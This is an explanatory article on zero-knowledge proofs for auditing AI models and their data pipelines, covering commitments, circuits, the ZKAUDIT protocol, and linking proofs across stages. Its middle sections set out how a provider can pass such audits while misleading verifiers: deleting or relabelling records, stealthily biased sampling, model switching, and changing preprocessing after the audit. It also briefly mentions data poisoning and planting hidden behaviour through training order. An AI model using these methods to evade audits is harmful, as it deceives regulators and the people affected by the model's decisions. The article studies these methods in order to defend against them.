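# Proving Database Queries and Data Preprocessing in Audits of AI Models

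## What is a cryptographic audit of a model?

A cryptographic audit lets outsiders check claims about a machine-learning model without seeing its weights or data. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts to fit example data. The company being audited publishes short values that commit it to specific weights and data, answers a question about them, and attaches a mathematical proof, which outsiders can check, that it computed the answer correctly.

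*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes the conflict that creates demand for such audits. Businesses treat weights and training data as trade secrets, and they often cannot release some data, such as medical records, at all. But outsiders have good reasons to want them checked. A rightsholder may want to know whether a company trained on their work, and a customer may want to know whether a provider is delivering what it promised. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists deviations that are hard to detect from outside, such as a provider serving a smaller model than it advertises or a training pipeline leaving out preprocessing that the company had declared.

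The older remedies have drawbacks. A company can publish everything and let others replay the training, but this ends the secrecy. It can give a trusted third party access, if the two sides can agree on one with the expertise to do the audit and the security to protect trade secrets. Several parties can also compute the result jointly without showing each other their inputs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated that doing this for one small image network, with protection against cheating participants, might take up to 5 petabytes of traffic and cost $450,000 in network fees alone.

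The prover, usually the audited company, holds the private data or model and produces the proof. A verifier is anyone who checks the proof. The auditor chooses the question and judges the answer, and may also act as a verifier.

### From raw records to a running model

Suppose a bank builds a model to score loan applications. Its data pass through six stages, and an auditor could ask a different question at each.

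| Stage | What the bank does | A question for an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Stores applications as they arrive | Did real applicants submit these records? |
| Selection | Keeps loans decided since 2020 | Did the bank drop any row that qualifies? |
| Transformation | Fills gaps, rescales incomes | Did every record go through the declared rule? |
| Training | Fits the weights | Did these weights come from that procedure and those data? |
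| Testing | Measures errors on held-back records | Is the reported error rate right? |
| Use | Scores new applicants | Did the declared model produce this score? |

Raw data are the records as the bank collected them. Preprocessing is every step that turns them into the data the model is trained, tested or run on. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) divides the pipeline similarly and adds a last stage, unlearning, in which a company removes the influence of particular records from a trained model. The paper found proof techniques for training and for use, but reported that current pipelines did not make the stage between the raw dataset and the training dataset fully verifiable.

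The question about collection differs from the others because it concerns the world outside the bank's computers. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) distinguish computational integrity from data integrity. Computational integrity means that an output came from running the stated program on the stated input. Data integrity means that the input came from the stated source, but even a perfectly verified source may be wrong. The proofs described below establish computational integrity.

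### Fixing the data in place

Before the bank answers any questions, the auditor must make it commit to one set of records. Otherwise, the bank could answer each question using whichever records make it look best. To commit, the bank publishes a short value, called a commitment, that it computes from its data. The commitment must be hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the data, and binding, meaning that the bank cannot later pass off other data as the data it committed to.

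The simplest commitments use a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length, typically 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A hash is therefore binding, but it doesn't hide a record that has few possible values. If a record holds only an age and a yes or no, an outsider could hash all of the perhaps two hundred possibilities and look for the match. To make the commitment hiding as well, the bank hashes each record together with a salt, a long random number that it keeps secret.

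One hash of the whole table would force the bank to show the whole table in order to show one row. A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, avoids this. For four records r1 to r4 with salts s1 to s4, and a hash function H, the bank computes:

```
h1 = H(r1, s1)   h2 = H(r2, s2)   h3 = H(r3, s3)   h4 = H(r4, s4)
h12 = H(h1, h2)                   h34 = H(h3, h4)
                 C = H(h12, h34)
```

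The bank publishes only C, the root. To show that r3 belongs to the table, it hands over r3, s3, h4 and h12. The verifier computes h3, then h34, then the root, and compares the result with C. The other three records stay hidden. If the bank had altered r3, it would have to break the hash function to find a second set of inputs that leads to the same root. A table of a million records needs only twenty neighbouring hashes, compared with two here.

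Other commitments replace the tree with a weighted sum of points on an elliptic curve. Adding these points is easy, and reversing the addition is assumed to be hard, but that assumption is open to question. In December 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced, jointly with OpenAI, that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected schemes, but *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a post in which Matthew Prince, the head of the network company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that anything built on elliptic curves is among them. A prover who could break the curve could swap the data after committing to it. Xia and colleagues note that hash-based proof systems avoid elliptic curves, which is a fair reason to prefer them for an audit that must remain valid for years.

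### Proving a statement about hidden data

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing beyond that fact. *PoneglyphDB* (Gu, Fang and Nawab, 2024), which describes a database system that proves its answers are correct, gives the example of an employer who proves the average salary in a staff table without disclosing any single salary. The average is public, and the private salaries, together with every intermediate value of the calculation, make up the witness.

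Such a proof system has to be complete, so that an honest prover always succeeds, and sound, so that a cheating prover has only a negligible probability of getting a false statement accepted. It also has to be zero-knowledge, which means that the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement being proved. The answer to a query can still reveal private data. For example, the average salary in a department of one person is that person's salary.

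Audits need a somewhat stronger form of soundness, called knowledge soundness, which requires the prover to know a witness and not just show that one exists. Balan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hash function that maps 257-bit inputs to 256-bit outputs. There are more inputs than outputs, so two inputs must share a hash, but proving this doesn't show that the prover has found them. Similarly, many conceivable tables would hash to the bank's root C, and some would no doubt give a favorable answer, but the auditor cares about the table the bank actually has. The documentation of Zcash's *halo2*, a software library for building such proofs, defines knowledge soundness through an extractor, an algorithm that must be able to compute the witness by observing exactly how the prover makes the proof. The bank must therefore know a table that hashes to C, and since it cannot find two,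 the proof is about that one.

Allen and colleagues point out that people in the cryptocurrency industry often write "ZK" for proofs that are short but not zero-knowledge. Such proofs may leak private records.

### A computation as a grid of equations

Proof systems of this kind check equations over a finite field rather than running programs. Here, a finite field means the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime, and any result of p or more is replaced by its remainder after division by p. With p = 13, for example, 7 + 9 is 3. Real systems use much larger primes, and Gu and colleagues use one of 254 bits.

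A circuit is a computation rewritten as equations over such a field. Gu and colleagues take 3(x + y)z as their example. With the private inputs x = 2, y = 5 and z = 4, the grid looks like this:

| Row | a | b | c | Equation for the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 | a + b = c |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 28 | a · b = c |
| 2 | 3 | 28 | 84 | a · b = c |

A prover could write 10 instead of 7 in row 1, continue with 40 and 120, and still satisfy every row equation. So the circuit also contains copy constraints: b in row 1 must equal c in row 0, b in row 2 must equal c in row 1, and a in row 2 must equal the constant 3. A last constraint copies 84 into a public column. The verifier knows all the equations and sees the 84, but the other cells stay private.

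A proof about millions of cells can be short because two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. The prover reads each column as the values of a polynomial, one value per row, and commits to these polynomials. The two sides of a certain equation between them are the same polynomial exactly when every constraint holds. The verifier tests the equation at one random element of the field, where the prover reveals the committed polynomials' values, with evidence that they match the commitments. For a grid of a few million rows over a 254-bit field, the chance that a false claim passes this test is below one in 2^220.

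Checking a proof takes little computation. Producing one takes much more, because the prover has to compute and commit to every cell. Xia and colleagues cite close to 15 minutes to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter language model, with a proof under 200 kilobytes. A fixed grid also cannot skip work. An ordinary program tests a condition and takes one branch, but the circuit typically computes both branches and picks a result, because a shape that depended on the data would leak information about the data.

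### Comparisons, division and decimals

Training a model consists largely of addition and multiplication, which are native to a field. Data preparation relies much more on comparing, dividing and rounding, which are not native.

Circuits can't compare numbers directly because numbers that wrap around at p have no order. With p = 13, 3 − 5 is 11, which looks like a large positive number. Circuits instead use a range check, in which the prover subtracts one number from the other and proves which range the result lies in. If both are 64-bit numbers, a positive difference also fits in 64 bits, while a negative one wraps to a value just below p, far outside that range.

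A direct range check for values from 0 to t would use the equation x(x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − t) = 0, whose degree grows with t and soon becomes impractical. The usual solution, which Gu and colleagues follow, is a lookup table. The prover splits the 64-bit number into eight bytes, proves that the bytes, weighted by powers of 256, add up to the number, and proves that each byte appears in a fixed table of the numbers 0 to 255, which all checks in the circuit share.

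For example, a lookup might check the private values 1, 3, 1, 0 against the table 0, 1, 2, 3. The prover sorts the values into 0, 1, 1, 3 and places them beside the table. Each sorted value must equal either the table entry next to it or the value just above it. The second 1 is next to a 2, but it passes because the value above it is also 1. A 7 would fail in any position because it is not in the table. The prover may also reorder the table column, and a further check with random numbers confirms that the prover changed nothing but the order of each column.

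Splitting a 32-byte number into bytes takes 289 constraints without lookups or 32 lookups with a table, according to *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025), though each lookup takes more work than one plain constraint. Even with lookups, the work adds up over many comparisons. *ZKBoost* (2026), which proves the training of decision-tree models, gives a formula for the work needed for one comparison. Under that formula, comparing 64-bit numbers with a byte table requires eleven extra committed values, eight lookups and three multiplications. The bank's filter on loan dates needs at least one comparison for every row, including the rows it throws away.

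Division in a field differs from ordinary division. With p = 13, for example, 5 divided by 2 is 9, because 2 · 9 = 18, which wraps to 5. To prove an ordinary division of a by c, the prover supplies the quotient b and the remainder r, and the circuit checks that a = b · c + r. For 17 divided by 5, that is 17 = 3 · 5 + 2. The circuit must also check that r lies between 0 and c − 1, or a cheating prover could claim a quotient of 2 and a remainder of 7. Range checks on the other numbers keep b · c + r from wrapping.

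Operations on floating-point numbers, the format in which most data software stores decimals, are the hardest to prove because each one involves aligning exponents and rounding. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) compared integers with floating-point numbers on the large matrix multiplications in one block of a 14-billion-parameter language model, for one token of input. The proofs took 95.46 seconds with integers and would take an estimated 33.87 hours with floating-point numbers, based on measurements of a few columns.

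Nearly everyone therefore multiplies decimals by a fixed factor and rounds them to whole numbers. More precision requires larger lookup tables and longer proofs, but too little can ruin the result. In one model that Yoon and colleagues tested, a table with 65,536 entries was so coarse at one step that two thirds of the inputs rounded to zero, and the model lost nearly all ability to predict text. A proof of that computation would still be valid, so an auditor should ask how closely the rounded version matches the software the company actually uses.

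### Who can check a proof, and when

The random test works only if the verifier reveals the point after the prover has committed. A prover who knew the point beforehand could build false polynomials that agree there. In an interactive proof, the two parties exchange messages, and the verifier is convinced because it chose the challenges itself. Someone who reads the exchange later can't be sure of this, because the two might have agreed on the challenges in advance.

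A non-interactive proof needs no live verifier. The prover hashes everything it has committed to so far and uses the hash as the challenge, a method known as the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. The prover cannot control the hash, and anyone can recompute it. The result is a single file that a regulator, a court or a journalist can check years later without the company's help. Gu and colleagues concede that interaction often allows smaller circuits, so an interactive proof may be more efficient when only one regulator needs to be convinced.

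A SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is a non-interactive proof that is short and quick to check. It is called an "argument" because its soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power. Some SNARKs depend on a public string made from a secret random number, and anyone who kept that number could forge proofs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues could use a string that more than 75 participants had produced together, which is safe if at least one participant was honest. Other SNARKs need no such setup.

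### What an audit claim looks like

With these parts an audit claim takes a standard form: this answer is F applied to the data behind commitment C. Written out, the prover knows data D and a salt s such that

Commit(D, s) = C and F(D) = y.

The function F, the commitment C and the answer y are public, and D and s are part of the witness. F might compute the share of applicants under 25 whom the bank refused. When the question also concerns the model, F takes the weights as a second input with their own commitment, as in ZKAUDIT, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' protocol.

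The scope of the claim depends on which data C covers. If the bank commits to its table after filtering and rescaling, F starts from that table, and the claim doesn't cover the applications that the filter removed. To include them, the bank would have to commit to the raw records and make the filter and the rescaling part of F.

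## Why can a valid proof about a model still mislead?

If somebody drops, invents or alters records before the commitment, a correctly proven answer may still be badly wrong about the people the data should cover. This requires no attack on the cryptography. ZKAUDIT, a protocol by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, is a clear example because it proves a great deal about a model but takes the trainer's data as given.

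### ZKAUDIT's two phases

Earlier proofs of training had covered small models such as logistic regression, or had left out the softmax, the step that turns a classifier's raw scores into probabilities. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues developed proofs for stochastic gradient descent that include the softmax. Stochastic gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network. The trainer runs a batch of examples through the model, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats with the next batch.

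The first phase of ZKAUDIT proves the training:

1. The trainer commits to each training example separately, sorts the commitments and publishes them.
2. A public source of random bits fixes the order in which training visits the examples. A trainer who could choose the order could use it to plant hidden behavior that appears only on certain inputs.
3. The trainer trains in that order and proves each batch, including the model's predictions, the error signals and the change in the weights.
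4. The trainer publishes these proofs with a commitment to the final weights.

In the second phase, a user sends an audit function F. The trainer runs F on the same data and weights and publishes the answer with a proof. The trainer also hashes the weights inside that proof, so anyone can compare the hash with the commitment from the first phase. This prevents the trainer from training one model and answering questions about another.

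Proving one training step on a single image took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. For whole training runs, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues did the training and then estimated what the proofs would cost at cloud prices. The cheapest run that came within one percentage point of ordinary accuracy would have cost $282. They also priced four kinds of audit:

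| Audit | Question | Data | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Does any training image resemble the rightsholder's work? | 1,020 flower photographs | $108 |
| Demographic | How are groups represented in the data? | The same photographs | $108 |
| Censorship | Does the recommender rank an item lower than it should? | 600 or 14,979 samples of film recommendations | $0.42 or $10.59 |
| Counterfactual | How would recommendations change after different training? | Two training runs on film ratings | $8,456 |

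Images of flowers have no demographic groups to compare, so the second row only tests how much computation the audit takes. The two rows are equal because both audits compute a result for every image and then compare or add up the results.

The censorship audit estimates an item's rank from a random sample. A sample large enough to keep the error below 5 percentage points with 90% confidence cost $0.42, and one large enough to keep it below 1 point cost $10.59. The actual errors were 1.1 and 0.1 points.

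Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compared the $8,456 with the $13 million that the average S&P 500 company pays for its financial audit. The comparison favors ZKAUDIT, because financial auditors also look for evidence that the recorded transactions took place.

### What ZKAUDIT left open

According to the paper, ZKAUDIT has two limits. It reveals the model's architecture, though not its weights, and it does not protect against data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data so that the model learns something harmful. A proof of training on poisoned data is still valid, because the weights did come from that data.

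Another limit is that the image experiments fine-tuned existing models instead of training new ones. The protocol allows a proof to start from public weights that somebody else trained, so the $108 copyright audit covered the flower photographs but not the images used to train the starting weights.

In a short appendix on auditing Twitter's recommender, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues write that the auditor also needs reason to believe that the input data are valid and that the company converted them correctly into the model's input format. They suggest combining ZKAUDIT with vSQL, a system for proving database queries, and with general-purpose tools such as RISC Zero, which proves that an ordinary program ran correctly. They did not build this combination. Later proofs of training, such as ZKBoost's, also start from whatever table the trainer commits to.

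### A lender loses 125 rows

Suppose a lender tests its loan model on 1,000 past applications, 500 each from groups A and B. The model approves 300 applicants from A and 200 from B. Before the audit, a preprocessing script deletes 125 of the declined applications from B because it labels them "incomplete".

| Records | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 20 points |
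| The remaining 875 | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 375 (53.3%) | 6.7 points |

Regulators often divide the lower approval rate by the higher one and expect a result of at least 0.8. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio, known as disparate impact, as its main measure. The deletion raises the lender's ratio from 0.67 to 0.89. Deleting 84 declined applications would have been enough to reach 0.8.

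The lender then commits to the 875 rows. It proves that the committed model made each of the 875 decisions and that the gap between the groups is 6.7 points. Both proofs verify, and both statements are true of the committed table. If the lender trains its next model on these rows, the proof of training verifies too. Zero knowledge makes the missing rows harder to notice, since the auditor cannot read the table and wonder why group B is smaller. The total of 875 is a clue only if the auditor learns it and knows from another source that 1,000 people applied.

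This can happen without the lender intending it. Scripts that delete rows with blank fields are common, and a loan officer who has already decided to decline an application may leave the form incomplete. Deleting incomplete rows then removes many declined applications and few approved ones, which most distorts the statistics for the group that the lender declines more often.

### Six kinds of data failure

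Several other faults would give the lender a similar result:

| Failure | What the lender might do | Gap in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Invented records | Add 143 fictitious approved applicants to B | 6.7 points |
| Omitted records | Delete 125 declined applicants from B | 6.7 points |
| Altered labels | Relabel 67 declined applicants from B as members of A | 6.7 points |
| A chosen test set | Pick 100 applicants from each group, with 60 and 53 approvals | 7 points |
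| Data swapped between stages | Train on one table and measure the gap on another | Whatever the second table gives |
| Different preprocessing in testing and in use | Fill blank incomes with the average in the test, which wins 67 more approvals in B, and with zero in use | 6.6 points, against 20 in use |

Relabeling takes about half as many records as deletion, because each relabeled record raises the approval rate in B and lowers it in A. An auditor who sees only a proven gap of 6.7 points cannot tell which of these changes was made, if any.

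The faults need different remedies. A signature from the source of each record could expose the invented applicants but not a deletion, since every remaining record is genuine. Data can be swapped between stages of a pipeline when the proofs for those stages aren't linked. Balan and colleagues ask for evidence that each stage's input is the previous stage's output, which separate proofs with unrelated commitments don't provide.

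*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) presents a system for proving fairness and describes two attacks that a provider can carry out without any false proof when an audit covers only one stage. In data forging, the provider builds an "easy" dataset on which the model looks fair. In model switching, the provider uses one model to answer the auditor and another to answer customers.

### Samples that look representative

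*Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) tests whether an auditor can recognize a manipulated sample by comparing it with what is generally known about the population. In one simulation, a lender required an income above 0.3 for members of a favored group and above 0.5 for everyone else, on a scale from 0 to 1. Incomes were spread evenly over the scale, so the true approval rates were 70% for the favored group and 50% for everyone else, a gap of 20 points.

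The simulated lender had 1,000 records and published 200 of them as evidence of its fairness. A crude way to choose them is to draw more approvals from one group and fewer from the other until the rates match, but this also distorts the incomes in each group. The stealthier method also makes the approval rates match, but it chooses the selection closest to the full data. It measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. Fukuchi and colleagues showed that an efficient algorithm can find the best selection.

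The detector had considerable help: 200 independent records from the same population and the information that income was the only feature that mattered, though not the lender's decisions on those records. It compared incomes using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between two distributions, once for everybody and once within each group. Over 100 repetitions, the selected samples had gaps below 10 points. When the lender aimed for 60% approvals in both groups, halfway between the true rates, each test flagged the sample about 5% of the time, the rate expected for an honest sample.

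The method also worked on real records. Fukuchi and colleagues started with 4,000 records of criminal defendants in Florida, scored by the COMPAS risk software, and selected 2,000 in which the difference between black and white defendants was much smaller. The selection was indistinguishable from a random one by the detector's distance measure. They repeated this with 2,000 records from Adult, a census dataset on income.

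Lafargue and colleagues considered a stronger detector, a supervisory authority that holds the full dataset and can compare the submitted sample with it using seven statistical tests at the 95% level. They trained neural networks on seven datasets and tried several ways to manipulate the test records. Then they searched for the sample with the highest disparate impact ratio among those that passed all seven tests.

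| Dataset | True ratio | Best undetected, 10% sample | Best undetected, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | none |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The tests did limit the cheating, and on four datasets no undetected sample came near a ratio of 0.8. The income dataset should worry the lender's auditor, because its true ratio is 0.67, the same as the lender's, and it passed easily at both sample sizes. The fraud dataset was also easy to manipulate, because only about 1% of its records have a positive label, so a few changes can shift the ratio a lot.

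The tests usually detected methods that altered people's characteristics, but had more difficulty detecting methods that reselected or reweighted real people. These results show the best case for a cheating company, which would have to know the tests in advance and draw many samples. Lafargue and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that the company knows the tests, and they advise auditors not to let it choose the sample.

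A verifier who never sees the full dataset could not run these tests directly. The company could commit to the full table and prove the test results as part of F, but then F might as well measure the gap on the whole table, if the company has enough compute to prove that.

### Ordinary choices and one bad value

Selective testing doesn't require an optimization algorithm. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, trained models to predict public health insurance coverage from US census data, using 61,440 combinations of design choices. Without changing a model or its predictions, they evaluated each one in 28 ways. These included merging all racial minorities into one group, leaving out small groups, and testing only on people from Los Angeles or only on citizens.

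The measure compares error rates between racial groups and runs from 0, for equal rates, to 1. For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart. A model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 on the full test data and 0 under another evaluation.

Very small groups probably explain part of this spread. One version of the measure takes the largest difference between any two groups, and the smallest group made up about 0.01% of the training data, so a few people could make the score extreme. The study is therefore weaker evidence about typical audits with two large groups. It still matters for how an audit claim is defined, because a company could commit to its data honestly, try all 28 evaluations in private, and prove only the most favorable result. The auditor can prevent this by fixing F, including the rule that selects the test records, before the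 company sees any results.

Data cleaning can also change an answer without anyone selecting records. In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) built proofs of fairness statistics for bank supervision and tested them on real US mortgage applications from 2022. They trained a simple approval model with four features and measured a gap of 9.11 points between white and nonwhite applicants in 102,477 held-out records.

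One batch of proofs then kept failing to finish because a single row had a loan-to-value ratio 2,932 standard deviations from the mean, probably a placeholder code left in the data. The researchers then applied a published rule that cut off each feature at its 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles. All 32 batches, with 32,768 records in total, now finished in about four seconds each, but the gap in the held-back data had fallen to 6.53 points.

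Uddin and colleagues say the single bad row distorted the fitted model and therefore the gap. They may be right, but the new rule also changed the extreme values of every feature, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that row. Either way, a bank could have proved a figure from the cleaned or the uncleaned data, provided the proofs finished, and a verifier would have had no reason to prefer one. If the bank publishes the rule, a supervisor can dispute it.

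Their protocol also tries to prevent banks from choosing the test records. The examiner issues an unpredictable number, which a fixed procedure uses to draw the sample. But they point out that a bank could curate the whole pool before the number arrives, and the proof of correct sampling would still verify. In the example, the examiner would get a fair random sample of the lender's 875 rows, with a gap of about 6.7 points. They propose that banks commit to the pool when they make their regular regulatory filings, but their experiments did not include this step.

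### Small samples and small groups

A company can also benefit from reporting on fewer records. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that reports a rate to an auditor over twelve rounds and overstates it by 5 percentage points. Their auditor knows the true rate but forgives any difference that chance could explain. For a reported rate p based on n records, the margin is

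1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p near 50%, the margin is 3.1 points for 1,000 records and 9.8 points for 100. When the company cut its sample from 1,000 to 100, its overstatement fell within the margin, and none of the three fixed audit schedules flagged it. A rule that rejected samples below 500 caught the company at the first audit, although it would also reject an honest company with few customers. The simulation used only synthetic data, so it doesn't measure how often real companies do this. The same arithmetic applies to proven figures, because a proof verifies the calculation but doesn't reduce the sampling error.

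Results for small groups are also easier to manipulate. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) reports that a provider that falsifies its model's answers during an audit needs to change fewer of them when the protected groups differ greatly in size. If the lender had only 50 applicants from group B and approved 20, reversing 7 rejections would raise the approval rate from 40% to 54%. With 500 applicants, the same increase would require 70 reversals.

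### Changes after the audit

Even a complete and honest test may describe a system that customers never meet. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much unfairness a company could add after passing an audit if it had to keep its answers only on the records that the auditor had checked. The gap can grow by at least

(N − k) / s,

where k is the number of records checked, s is the size of the larger group, and N counts the decisions that the company could reverse to widen the gap. When N is smaller than k, the bound is zero.

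For the lender, those decisions are the 200 declined applicants in A and the 200 approved applicants in B, so N is 400. If the auditor checks 100 records, the gap can grow by 300/500, or 60 points, from 20 to 80. This holds even if the auditor picks the 100 records that best limit the increase. The calculation assumes a model flexible enough to give any answer on any unchecked record. In experiments with ordinary logistic regression and neural networks, Verma and colleagues found smaller increases than their formula gives, though larger audits did not eliminate the increases.

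A company that proves cryptographically that each decision came from committed weights cannot switch models. Proving every decision takes a lot of computation, so in Franzese and colleagues' method, customers give the auditor commitments to their queries, and the auditor later has the provider prove a random selection of the answers. The provider cannot substitute queries that would make the audit easier to pass, because the commitments fix what customers asked. For a network of 42.5 million parameters, the audit took 9.7 seconds per query.

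OATH defines a query as a finished list of features, but a loan application rarely arrives that way. The lender's own software reads the application, converts the units and fills in missing values. Without changing the committed weights, the lender could replace missing incomes with the average during the audit and with zero afterwards. The model would still compute correctly, but it would decline applicants it had approved in the audit.

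## How are separate proofs joined into one chain?

The lender's missing rows went unnoticed because its proofs began with a table that already lacked them. To prevent this, the lender must prove every stage of the pipeline and start each proof from the data that the previous stage produced. A shared commitment joins the proofs, because the same value fixes the output of one stage and the input of the next.

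### Three checks in every proof

Suppose a stage runs a program P on a table D_in and produces a table D_out. The prover shows that it knows both tables and their salts, s_in and s_out, such that

```
Commit(D_in, s_in)   = C_in     the input opens the previous commitment
P(D_in)              = D_out    the stated program ran on that input
Commit(D_out, s_out) = C_out    the output opens a new commitment
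```

The program and the two commitments are public, and the tables and salts stay private. For whole AI pipelines, Balan and colleagues propose checking the commitments from the previous process, running the current one, committing to its outputs, and proving that all of this happened correctly.

For the lender, suppose the declared rule fills in blank fields instead of deleting the rows that contain them. A chain of three proofs then leads from the applications to the approval gap:

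| Stage | Input | Program | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | C0, for 1,000 applications | Fill blanks, rescale incomes | C1, for 1,000 prepared rows |
| Scoring | C1, and W for the model's weights | Run the model on every row | C2, for 1,000 groups and decisions |
| Measurement | C2 | Compare approval rates | 20 points, published |

The commitment W comes from a separate proof of training, so the full structure branches. The verifier checks each proof and confirms that C1 and C2 each have the same value wherever they appear.

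Now the lender wants to report a gap of 6.7 points. After preparing the data, it removes 125 declined applicants in group B and tries to continue with the remaining 875 rows.

| What the lender tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Scores the 875 rows but names C1 as the input | The input check fails, because these rows don't open C1 |
| Makes a new commitment, C1\*, and names it as the input to scoring | The scoring proof verifies, but the verifier sees that preparation ended in C1 and scoring began with C1\* |
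| Names C1\* as the output of preparation too | The program check fails, because the declared rule turns 1,000 applications into 1,000 rows |
| Writes the deletion into the preparation program | Every proof verifies, but the auditor can read the rule and object |
| Starts from a commitment to 875 raw applications | Every proof verifies, unless the lender has already published C0 |

A verifier who checked each proof but did not compare the commitments would accept the lender's second attempt. The last attempt shows why the date of the first commitment matters.

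### Why not prove everything at once?

Balan and colleagues give three reasons against using a single proof for the whole pipeline, although it would need no commitments in the middle. First, designing such a proof is a large task, and the company might have to repeat much of it for each model architecture or data format. Second, the company would have to prove the training again with every decision. Third, a proof system that suits training may be inefficient for inference, and vice versa.

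In the ZKAUDIT experiments, proving a training run that produced a reasonably accurate model cost hundreds of times as much as the smallest audit. With a chain, the lender pays for the training proof once and can keep the proofs of earlier stages if it changes the preparation rule for new applications.

Each boundary adds work, however, because the prover must commit to a table on one side and open it on the other. A boundary between filling blanks and rescaling incomes makes little sense if nobody needs the table in between. Balan and colleagues suggest that proofs of training and inference could start from raw data and cover the transformations too. Boundaries are best placed where several later proofs use the same data or where one company hands data to another.

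### Two gaps in existing pipelines

In their 2025 review, Balan and colleagues found that few systems connected the output of one stage to the input of the next. They identified two gaps, one between raw data and training data and the other between training and use.

The chain also has to cover how data is selected and transformed before training. A company may use an AI filter to remove explicit or copyrighted images from a collection. To prove that it did this correctly, it would need a proof of inference for every image the filter examined, including the rejected ones. If the remaining images are compressed, the proof also has to cover their decompression before training.

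Companies usually repeat the same transformations when the model is in use. A chain can enforce this if the proofs of training, testing and inference all refer to the same preparation program. The lender then could not fill blank incomes with the average during the audit and with zero afterwards.

A proof of training shows only that the company has a properly trained model, and a proof of inference shows only that some model produced the output, so the two proofs together don't show that the trained model produced it. ZKAUDIT links them with a shared commitment to the weights, but many other systems use incompatible proofs for training and inference. Inference proofs also often start from a model that software has already converted into a circuit, so a customer has to trust the conversion.

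A complete chain still covers only the computations that somebody proves, so a company could use a different model for customers whose decisions it doesn't prove. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira et al., 2025) suggests closing this "deployment integrity gap" by recording every input and output in a chain of hashes tied to the committed model, or by having secure hardware identify the running software.

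### The cost of hashing inside a circuit

The most direct way to check that a table opens C_in is to recompute the commitment inside the circuit. This works with any proof system, but the hashing can take far more work than the computation the auditor cares about.

Standard hash functions such as SHA-256 were designed for ordinary processors. They shift and combine individual bits, so a circuit has to split each number into bits and needs equations for every operation. Cryptographers have therefore developed circuit-friendly hash functions, such as Poseidon, which add and multiply whole field elements. Proving a Poseidon hash takes much less computation, but researchers have spent far less time trying to break Poseidon than SHA-256.

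An audit may need both. A data supplier might already have published a SHA-256 hash of its records, for instance. The prover can then make a second commitment with a cheaper scheme and prove that both hold the same data:

```
SHA-256(D, s) = A   and   Commit(D, t) = B
```

The linking proof computes SHA-256 once, and every later proof can start from B. A verifier still needs the linking proof, because A and B look like unrelated numbers.

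### Commit-and-prove SNARKs

Most proof systems commit to the columns of the circuit's grid. These internal commitments depend on how the software arranges the computation, so they can't simply replace a commitment that the lender published months earlier. A commit-and-prove SNARK connects the internal commitments to the published one without hashing the data again. Its public statement includes one or more outside commitments, and the proof guarantees that those commitments contain specified parts of the witness.

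LegoSNARK, a 2019 design by Campanelli, Fiore and Querol, adds a linking proof which shows that an outside commitment and an internal one hold the same values. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) explain in *Artemis* that such designs can be awkward in practice because they typically require the committed values to be together and in order, while modern proof software scatters and rearranges them to save work. LegoSNARK and a similar design called Lunar also require a type of elliptic-curve commitment that, in practice, depends on a trusted setup.

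Artemis compares the values in the circuit with the values in the outside commitment. It treats a table as the coefficients of a polynomial, so the values 4, 0 and 7 become 4 + 0·X + 7·X². After the prover has fixed the values in the circuit, the verifier picks a random number β. The circuit evaluates its polynomial at β, and the prover separately shows the value of the polynomial in the outside commitment at β. The two results must match.

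With p = 13 and β = 2, the example gives 4 + 0 + 28 = 32, which is 6 modulo 13. If the prover changes the 7 to an 8, the result is 10 and the check fails. But a prover who knew β in advance could use 2, 1 and 7, which also give 32. Real systems use much larger fields, where two different tables would almost never pass the check by chance.

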